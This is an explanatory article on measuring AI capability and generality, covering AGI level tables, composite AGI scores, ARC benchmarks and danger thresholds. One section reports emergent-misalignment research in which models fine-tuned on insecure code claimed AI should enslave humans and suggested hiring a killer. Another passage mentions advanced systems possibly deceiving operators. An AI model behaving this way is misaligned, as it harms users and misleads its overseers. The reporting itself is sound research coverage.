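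Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article for general readers, reports "~88% accuracy" for the method on new tasks. That figure appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o, which was measured on familiar tasks and is not the share of predictions that were correct. With an AUROC of 0.75, the predictor wrongly ranks about one in four pairs of a success and a failure. This is good enough to help choose between models for a job, but not to rule out a rare and dangerous failure.

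Zhou and colleagues note that their method has very few questions at level 5 or above, and that its scales leave out robotics and images. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, so stronger models may need harder questions. The predictor learns from a model's own results, so a newly released model has to be tested before the predictor can be used on it. The scales describe what a model can do, but developers also need to know what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) draws on the same rubrics to study how to measure these propensities.

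### What changes for control

Developers can't block the harmful uses of a general-purpose model the way AlphaZero's software blocks illegal moves, because harmful and harmless uses rely on the same weights. A model that can find a security flaw in its user's own software can also find one in a hospital's. Developers therefore test the model in the domains where misuse would be worst, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and restrict what it does or who may use it there.

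OpenAI sets separate danger thresholds for each domain. For example, its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (February 2026), a published account of the model's tests and safeguards, treats the coding model as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution. This was the first model OpenAI launched at that level. In September, OpenAI put a later model, GPT-6 Astra, at the next level up, "Critical". The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

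Restrictions like these leave the ability in the weights, so they are only as good as the refusals and the checks on users. The tests also cover only the dangers that somebody thought to look for. Developers can treat domains separately only if training in one doesn't change behaviour in the others, and sometimes it does.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. It also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code. It claimed that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hired killer to a user who was tired of her husband.

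The team measured this with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second model judged how harmful each answer was, and the team discarded incoherent answers. Answers counted as misaligned if they were harmful or contrary to the developers' intentions. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. The rate was about 50% for the more recent GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

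They ran three controls to find the cause. They trained one set of models on secure code and another on data that taught them to comply with harmful requests. A third set trained on the same insecure code, but in conversations where the user asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. None of the controls became broadly misaligned in the same way. In a post on the original experiments, Betley, Tan and colleagues report 10 training runs for the insecure-code models and six for each control, so a single unlucky run cannot explain the difference. The third control is the most informative because the code was identical and only its apparent purpose changed. This suggests that the insecure-code models picked up something about what kind of assistant would secretly supply flawed code.

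Betley and colleagues also produced the effect without code, by training on sequences of numbers that included many with ugly associations, such as 666. The misalignment was strongest when the test questions asked for answers in the same format as the training data. Similarly, asking the insecure-code models to reply with a Python program raised their rate of bad answers and revealed misalignment in some models that had seemed unaffected, so a safety test that uses only ordinary conversation could miss it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) paired 6,000 questions in each of several domains with wrong advice. Both blatantly and subtly wrong advice had the effect, and more strongly than insecure code did.

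Other researchers have since repeated the insecure-code result, though not in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it again in GPT-4o, with a rise of 23 percentage points on a test of deception and 13 on a more general test of alignment. It then tested models from four other families, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, and counted the effect as consistent only if it appeared in both training runs. Models that were better aligned to begin with tended to worsen more, even after allowing for size, perhaps partly because they had more room to get worse.

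The leading explanation is that a model has internal features, or patterns of activity, that are common to many kinds of bad behaviour, so narrow training that strengthens one of these features also affects the other behaviours. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identified one such feature, which it calls a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active on unrelated questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that fine-tuning shifted a model's internal activity in similar ways on training prompts and test questions. They could also partly predict, from the model's activity before fine-tuning, which questions would get bad answers, so the outcome seems to depend on the original model as well as the new data.

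It is less clear how much harm this would do in practice. Betley and colleagues concede that their questions may not predict real damage, and most of the training data in these studies came from other language models. The insecure-code models also still tended to refuse openly harmful requests, so a developer who checked only for refusals might miss the problem.

When a company fine-tunes a general-purpose model for one job, safety tests of the original model may no longer hold, even in domains the new training never touched. Stopping the training early is not an easy fix, because in one open model that Betley and colleagues tracked, the narrow skill and the misalignment developed too closely together. Other remedies look more promising. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that insecure code had to make up at least 75% of the examples to cause misalignment, and that a little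 further training on good examples, even from another domain, notably reduced it.

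## The Levels of AGI table and later scorecards against human abilities

In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models such as GPT-4 already were AGI, because they could discuss many topics and attempt many tasks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, agreed that generality was essential, but objected that a model does not yet perform well enough if its code or mathematics is not reliably correct. In 2023 their group at Google DeepMind had posted a table called Levels of AGI, which rates systems on both breadth and performance. The group revised it in 2025.

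### How the table rates a system

The table has two columns for generality, narrow and general. A narrow system performs a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. A general system performs a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones, which involve managing one's own thinking and learning. The rows are levels of performance relative to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

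| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
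| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

Morris and colleagues call the placements approximate. Most of the examples date from 2023 or earlier, so the empty cells can't be used to judge the models of 2026.

A general system's overall rating is the level it meets or exceeds on most cognitive tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT wrote short essays at the Competent level but was still at the Emerging level in mathematics and factual accuracy, so it counted as "Emerging AGI" overall. Morris and colleagues want developers to publish a system's levels on different kinds of task along with its overall rating.

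The ratings concern what a system can do, so they don't depend on Searle's question of whether it understands anything. A system can qualify without a body and before anyone deploys it. Different definitions of AGI fit different rows. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that act largely on their own and do most paid work better than people, and Morris and colleagues match this definition to level 4. Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, fits level 2, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's fits level 1. Two people may therefore agree about a model's abilities but disagree about whether it is AGI because they have different rows in mind.

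### Why learning belongs to the general column

Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new skills as part of generality, rather than as a further level above the others, because developers cannot prepare a system in advance for every use that people will find for it. They expect that a system may move up to the next level faster once it acquires this ability. They also think an AGI test should include knowing when to ask for help and modelling what other people think.

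This choice makes learning hard to see in a rating. In the earlier invented example, System C scored 40% on five tasks but learned a sixth very quickly. In the table, its quick learning would count as one good result among several poor ones. A network that learns its way around new mazes would be in the narrow column, where the speed of its learning would not count separately. ChatGPT is in the general column even though its weights stay fixed while people use it, so the table evidently does not require a system to keep what it learns. In a later framework, however, Burnell and colleagues, who include several of the table's authors, note that many current systems learn only in training or in context, and hold that robust behaviour requires a system to retain new knowledge and skills over time.

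### Autonomy is a separate choice

A second table lists levels of autonomy, which describe how much people leave to the system. These are separate from the levels of AGI, although more capable systems make higher autonomy practical.

| Autonomy level | Example | Capability at which it becomes likely | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Sketching with a pencil | None | No new ones |
| 1: Tool | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of industries |
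| 2: Consultant | Summarising documents on request | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust, targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Emotional attachment to AI, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | AI-led scientific discovery with human guidance | Expert AGI | Mass job displacement |
| 5: Agent | A fully autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

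A narrow system usually needs a higher performance level than a general one to fill the same role. General systems perform unevenly across tasks, so an Emerging AGI may already be at the Competent or Expert level on the task a user gives it.

The people who deploy a system can give it less autonomy than it can handle. For example, even if cars can drive themselves everywhere, an examiner will want a learner to take the driving test without that help. Limiting autonomy gives developers a way to control a system without making the model less capable.

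Morris and colleagues also link risks to the capability levels. Below Expert AGI, they expect most risks to come from how people use the system, whether accidentally or deliberately. Expert AGI would make fewer mistakes but could displace many workers. At the two highest levels, a system that outperforms its operators might deceive them in pursuit of a badly specified goal. Risk also depends on the order in which a system gains skills, since expertise in chemical engineering could be dangerous in a system that has not yet acquired strong ethical reasoning.

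Misalignment does not seem to be limited to the top levels. Betley and colleagues produced broad misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o, a successor to the models in the Emerging row. A person chose the training data, so this might count as accidental misuse, but nobody had asked for the resulting behaviour.

### Which tasks, and how many of them?

The table does not specify which tasks make up the "wide range" or what share of them a system must pass. Morris and colleagues expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people's abilities are also uneven and people still count as generally intelligent. They leave open whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. If none are, a system that failed every learning task could still be rated general by passing enough of the others, even though the column's definition includes learning tasks.

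Suppose a test has 100 tasks and a system matches the median skilled adult on 92 of them. The system is a Competent AGI if the required share is 90%, but not if it is 95%. If the testers then add ten tasks that require remembering earlier conversations, and the unchanged system fails them all, its share drops to 84%, below both thresholds.

Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark", though they did not propose a test of their own. Testers would keep adding tasks that resemble the things people value, including open-ended tasks that a computer can't easily grade. They argue that once a system passes most of these, including the new ones, any remaining failures will be too unusual to matter in practice. That seems right only if the testers look hard for failures, since KataGo passed every ordinary test of Go but lost to strategies found by deliberately searching for its weaknesses.

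Another problem is that the table's two columns classify systems only as narrow or general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) call the table a valuable starting point, but argue that generality comes in degrees and that forecasting a system's impact requires specifying how general it is. They propose five degrees of generality above zero and apply them to four systems.

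| Degree | What the system can do | Systems rated |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Most domains of human cognitive work | None |
| G.5 | Every human cognitive task | None |

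These degrees distinguish a driverless car from a Go program, while the DeepMind table puts both in the same column. They are still coarse at the top, because G.3 covers everything between a few domains and half of them. The scale describes only breadth, since it doesn't use percentiles to define "mastery" or require a system to learn new skills.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rate systems on autonomy, the complexity of the goals they can pursue, and efficacy. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters, so a simulated game counts for less than a public road. The Waymo car is less general than ChatGPT-3.5, but it rates 4 out of 5 for both autonomy and efficacy, while the chatbot rates 2 for both. A regulator who used generality as a measure of danger would therefore rank the two systems in the wrong order. For agents as autonomous as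 the car, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest continuous monitoring and a way to override them.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplies the list of tasks missing from the DeepMind table. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd contrasts the paper's list of specific abilities with the table's vague "wide range".

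The list comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading account of human mental abilities. Psychologists built the theory over decades with factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten of the resulting groups and gave each ten points.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Saying what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
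| Reading and writing | Finding the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Adding a number to a list and reversing it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling what a user said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil; not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
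| Visual processing | Working out which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading quickly; reacting to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026, the companion website from Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores for only these two models, so the 57% applies to a model from 2025 and not to its successors.

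The parts of the score most directly concerned with learning are long-term memory storage, worth ten points, and a one-point test in which the system must infer an unstated sorting rule from being told whether each attempt was right. GPT-5 scored zero on both. A model could score 89% without any of these 11 points, whereas Morris and colleagues treat learning as a prerequisite for generality. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten separate scores alongside the total.

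They also warn about "capability contortions", in which a system's strength in one area hides a weakness in another. For example, a developer can paste a whole project into a model's input so that the model appears to remember it. This works for a while, but it takes a lot of computation and fails on jobs that need weeks of accumulated experience. Similarly, a search tool can correct facts that a model makes up without improving the model's own recall. As with the calculator in a harness, this matters less to a buyer of the whole product than to someone asking what the model can do alone.

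People work out the score by hand, grading an AI system against a set of task descriptions with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the exact questions, and Hendrycks and colleagues advise rephrasing questions to catch developers who do. But two careful graders can also reach different totals, and without a fixed set of questions it is hard to tell which is right.

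### The problem with averages

The total is an arithmetic mean, so a strong domain can make up for a weak one. Suppose a system scores 0.6 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is

(9 × 0.6 + 0) / 10 = 0.54

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root:

(0.6⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0

A second system that scores 0.54 in every domain gets 0.54 by both methods. The arithmetic mean is therefore the same for both systems, although only the first is completely unable to do something. The geometric mean gives the first system 0, as if it could do nothing at all. It is also extremely sensitive to scores near zero. If the first system's tenth score rises from 0 to 0.01, its arithmetic mean rises by only 0.001, but its geometric mean jumps from 0 to 0.40.

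Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid choosing between them. Both belong to a family of generalised means, which for scores s₁ to s_n is

M_p = ((s₁^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises weak domains even more. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest single score. Fourati averages M_p over every value of p from −1 to 1:

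AUC = ½ ∫ M_p dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

AUC stands for "area under the curve". Fourati applied it to the domain scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, starting from a total of 58% for GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues now give that total as 57%.

| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

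GPT-5 scored 0% for memory storage, which would normally make its geometric mean 0. The mean comes out at 16% because Fourati replaces every zero with a millionth, which he describes as the smallest competence a test could detect, so that a single zero doesn't reduce the whole mean to 0. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for memory storage, the same formula would give a geometric mean of about 39% and an AUC of about 36%, raising the AUC by half. No hand-graded test of memory is precise to one percentage point.

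Fourati offers outside evidence for the measure. Two versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, and these scores are closer to the measure's 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's 7% on the measure is close to the 6% it scored on a hard collection of reasoning tasks. This support is weak because it compares only two models on two different tests, and percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance. In a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, Fourati found that models with similar averages could differ sharply in how balanced their scores were, which supports the narrower claim that an average hides imbalance.

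The result also depends on how finely testers divide the domains, because with enough subdivisions nearly any system would score zero somewhere. Fourati recalculated the domain scores from their parts, using geometric means. GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning fell from 70% to 19%, or to 5% when every part counted equally, because it scored zero on the sorting-rule test. Its score for auditory processing fell from 60% to almost zero.

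A strict geometric mean would also give many people a total of zero. A deaf adult, for example, might score 0 for auditory processing and so be rated as having no general intelligence. The arithmetic mean, which could still give that person up to 90%, is much closer to the truth. Memory storage supports Fourati's argument better, because an assistant that forgets everything overnight will do worse at many jobs that also require reasoning and knowledge. Whether one zero should make the total zero depends on how much the other abilities rely on the missing one. That can vary by domain, so a single formula for all ten is unlikely to be right.

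### A profile instead of a total

Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem by not calculating a total. Their framework, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The framework treats learning as a separate faculty, with subtypes such as learning by watching others and learning by practice.

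Testers would measure each faculty with several held-out tasks in different formats, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score. An independent party would check the tasks and the results. A large sample of adults, representative of those who have at least finished secondary school, would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. A system's profile would show the percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty and how uncertain each estimate is.

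The comparison group differs from the one in the Levels of AGI table, which would change the results. Suppose one in ten people in the new sample can program, and a model programs better than half of them. The model is at the 50th percentile by the table's standard, which counts only programmers. In the new sample it also beats the nine in ten who can't program, so it is at the 95th. Anyone who claims that a model has reached "the level of an average person" therefore needs to specify the comparison group.

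Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of the people would be above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be. The number would be higher in practice because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but most of the sample would still fall short. Hendrycks and colleagues' standard is also demanding, since a score of 100% requires mastery of every domain, which an ordinary college graduate would not reach. A model can fall short of either standard and still be broader than many individual people.

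The framework is still a plan, and its published profiles describe invented systems. Burnell and colleagues say existing tests have large gaps in learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, and they are working with academics to build tests that fill them. They also acknowledge that researchers have not yet shown how a weakness in each faculty affects practical work.

### Are human tests valid for machines?

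A psychological test is useful because its results help predict how people will do on tasks that are not on it. Psychologists know from testing many people that a person who can repeat a long string of digits probably also has a good memory for other things. The same connection can't be assumed in a machine, since even a pocket recorder repeats digits perfectly. Morris and colleagues warn that many human tests may not measure the intended ability in a computer, or may not reflect its real uses, and they want researchers to check each test before adopting it.

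GPT-4, for example, earned full marks for writing and none for recognising letters, a test with questions such as which letter is missing from "do_r". That combination would be very puzzling in an adult, but GPT-4 struggles with letters because it receives text as tokens, not as individual letters. The zero reflects a real weakness, but not the illiteracy it would indicate in a person.

Speed is another doubtful case. Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of the total score because human intelligence tests measure it. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring it separately from their ten faculties because a computer's response time also depends on its hardware and network connection. Without the speed domain, GPT-5's average would be 60% instead of 57%.

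The case for human tests is that people are the only agreed example of general intelligence, although some researchers deny that even human intelligence is general. Psychologists have also spent a century finding abilities that a list drawn up by AI developers might omit, such as long-term memory, which few AI benchmarks covered. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite studies in which many of a model's capabilities rise with the amount of computing used to train it. This suggests that abilities are connected in machines too, but it does not show that they fall into the same ten groups. Showing this would take a factor analysis of many different AI systems, but systems built in similar ways from similar data may not vary enough to reveal the groups.

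Until then, the scores are most reliable as measures of performance on the tasks themselves. An employer should know if a model can't recall yesterday's conversation, whether or not "long-term memory storage" is a natural division of a machine's abilities. A high score is harder to interpret, because it can result from training on similar questions or help from a tool. The scores also need caution as predictors of danger. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI that could engineer a pandemic and AI that could run a cyberattack on a power grid as categories separate from AGI. Both might arrive before AGI, and a model with a mediocre total score could already belong to one of them.

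## ARC: testing whether a system can learn an unfamiliar task

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. To test for it, Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles designed to measure how well an AI system handles unfamiliar tasks rather than skills it may have practised. AI systems did badly on the puzzles for about five years. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the third version of the test, depending on the software around the model.

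### Degrees of generalisation

Chollet defines generalisation as the ability to handle situations or tasks that differ from those encountered before. He grades systems by how large the difference can be.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing new, because its developers know every case in advance | A noughts-and-crosses program that works through every position |
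| Local, or robustness | New cases of a known task, after many examples | A program that tells cats from dogs in photos it has not seen |
| Broad, or flexibility | A wide category of related tasks, including situations its developers did not foresee | A robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | People |

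Chollet reserves "generality" for extreme generalisation across the tasks that fit within human experience. In 2019 he thought arguably no AI system had reached even the broad degree. He rejects universality, a possible fifth degree covering any task that might come up in our universe, as a goal because human intelligence is itself specialised and a measure of intelligence needs a definite range of tasks.

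A task can be new to a system without being new to the people who built it. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Its developer knew what such puzzles looked like, so in Chollet's view he had solved them himself and written the method into the program. Chollet therefore wants tests that use tasks neither the system nor its developers have seen before, to measure what he calls developer-aware generalisation.

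He objects to testing flexibility with a longer list of tasks for the same reason. If developers know the list, they can train for each task or build in knowledge that helps with it, so a test of 100 known tasks measures 100 skills rather than flexibility. New levels of a familiar video game have the same problem, especially if developers have the program that generates the levels and can train the system on as many as they like.

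Developers can make a system skilled at a task by giving it enough practice. OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play, beat top human players. But it played a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players below champion level had found reliable ways to beat it. Chollet suggests training a program on one game and then measuring how much experience it needs to learn related games that its developers have never seen.

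### Intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency

In simplified form, Chollet's measure is

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × GD / (P + E)]

- ω is the value that the evaluator places on the task. A task with no relevance to people can have a value of zero.
- θ is the level of skill that the system has to reach.
- GD, the generalisation difficulty, is how far the test differs from what the system practised.
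- P stands for "priors", the relevant knowledge that the system starts with.
- E is experience, the relevant new information that it receives in training.

The full formula also weights each possible course of training by its probability, so a system that reaches the required skill only some of the time scores lower.

Chollet defines P, E and GD by the lengths of computer programs, starting from the shortest program that does the task well enough, called the solution here. P is the fraction of the solution that the system's starting state already supplies. E is the total further information the system receives over all the steps of training, measured on the same scale. GD is the fraction of the solution that a programmer would still have to write if they already had the starting system and the shortest program that gets every practice case right. If that practice program already passes the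 test, GD is zero and the task adds nothing to the system's measured intelligence.

He gives an example with labelled points on a line. The point at −0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true", so a very short rule, "true above zero", fits both. The rule fails on the next point, at −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stored the first two points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. The simplest rule that fits past cases may therefore leave out information needed for a future one.

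Suppose two systems reach 90% on a task, one after 10 examples and the other after 10,000. If they started with the same knowledge, the first learns more efficiently. But its developers may have given it most of the solution, so that the 10 examples only filled in a detail. The table compares these possibilities using invented figures, with a task value of 1.

| System | Examples | P | E | GD | 0.9 × GD / (P + E) |
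|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Slow learner | 10,000 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| System with a head start | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.045 |

The slow learner's experience exceeds 1 because information counts as new until the learner absorbs it, so repeated lessons add to the total. (For simplicity, the first two systems have the same GD, although 10,000 examples would normally cover more of the task.) The head start lowers the last result by raising P and leaving the system little to work out. By this measure, that system is worse than the slow learner, although counting examples alone would rank it equal to the fast one.

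No general method can calculate the length of the shortest program, so the formula is more useful for deciding what a fair test must control than for scoring real systems. Chollet recommends comparing systems only over the same range of tasks, at the same level of skill, and with similar built-in knowledge. The last condition is very hard to meet with large language models. The enormous amount of text that GPT-3 trained on counts as experience if we start measuring before training, and as built-in knowledge if we start at the user's prompt, but it belongs in the formula's denominator either way.

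The definition also separates a learner from what it produces. In Chollet's terms, AlphaZero's training method is the "intelligent system" and the trained chess player is a "skill program", so a high chess rating measures the player and not the training method.

### From coloured grids to unexplained games

An ARC puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, about three on average, and another grid whose partner is missing. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, the first grid shows a diagonal line leading towards a red obstacle, and in the second the line continues and bounces off it. The test-taker has to work out the rule, choose the size of the missing grid and draw it. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells with 10 colours, and the original version allowed three attempts to get every cell right.

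The puzzles contain no words or cultural symbols. They draw on knowledge that, according to one theory in developmental psychology, people are born with. This includes the expectation that objects persist and move as wholes, and a basic grasp of small numbers, shapes and goals. Chollet designed the puzzles this way to try to make P similar for people and machines. To limit practice, he made each of the 1,000 tasks different, mostly without a generator program, and kept 200 of them private.

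Chollet listed several weaknesses of ARC himself. Nobody had shown that success at ARC predicted success at anything else, and the tasks might overlap enough to allow shortcuts. He also thought it would be better to let test-takers experiment and to measure how much feedback they needed before they could solve a task reliably.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests and calls the original test ARC-AGI-1. In March 2025 it released ARC-AGI-2, which keeps the grids but combines several steps or rules in one puzzle. People need about 300 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1.

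ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a screen of 64 by 64 cells on which nothing moves until the player acts. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. A model is told little more than that it is playing a game and should try to win, so it has to explore, discover the rules, work out the goal and plan how to reach it.

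The score depends on how many actions the model takes, including those spent exploring. If a typical successful human needs 10 actions to finish a level and the model needs 20, the model scores (10/20)², or 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but an average person would score well below 100%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the test only if at least two of them finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

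### The course of the scores

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that most AI approaches scored below 20% until 2024. That year entrants reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a system adjusts its weights on a puzzle's own examples before answering.

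OpenAI's o1 and o3, reasoning models that work through intermediate steps before answering, also made progress around that time. Language models without such reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, despite years of growth in their size and training data. This supports Chollet's distinction between stored skill and the ability to handle something new, because systems improved by adapting to the puzzle they were given.

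| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% |
| Late 2025 | Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% |
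| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's launch announcement (2026) put frontier AI at 0.26% on ARC-AGI-3. The 0.50% is the best model's score at release, which the foundation's paper reported in April. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported both of Astra's scores on 3 September. They were apparently still the highest in early October, when Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* called them record-breaking.

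A much simpler program had already scored 12.58% on three hidden games in a preview competition in summer 2025. It learned to predict which actions would change the picture and used these predictions to guide a search, but it still relied on chance to find a winning combination. The percentages are not comparable because the full test used different games, but the program's result is a reason not to treat a low score as proof of any understanding.

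### The harness dispute

When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it gave every model the same prompt and no tools, and it excluded results from special harnesses from its official scores. It had evidence that such results could be misleading. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after seeing three of the public games, and the foundation then tested it on the others. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that a specially engineered harness adds human knowledge of particular games and does not make the model better at unfamiliar ones.

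In July 2026 OpenAI made a different complaint about the official harness, which deleted a model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting it off, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

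OpenAI had a stake in the result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra on hidden games also found a large effect. ARC Prize now publishes scores for two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same interface and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score and cost | Provider Adapter: score and cost |
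|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. Many news reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. In a like-for-like comparison, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase for models released in the same year.

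The objection to the Duke harness does not fully apply to the adapter, because retained reasoning and compaction are general features of OpenAI's ordinary products and contain no hints about the games. Human players remember why they made their last move, so a harness that deletes the model's earlier reasoning puts it at a disadvantage that no human tester had. The higher score seems more relevant for comparing the model with people or predicting how the product will perform. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, although its scores partly reflect how well each model writes notes to itself.

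Neither score measures the model's weights alone. But Astra's 99.9% does depend on the model, because a harness that only preserves memory can't play the games by itself.

### What a high score establishes

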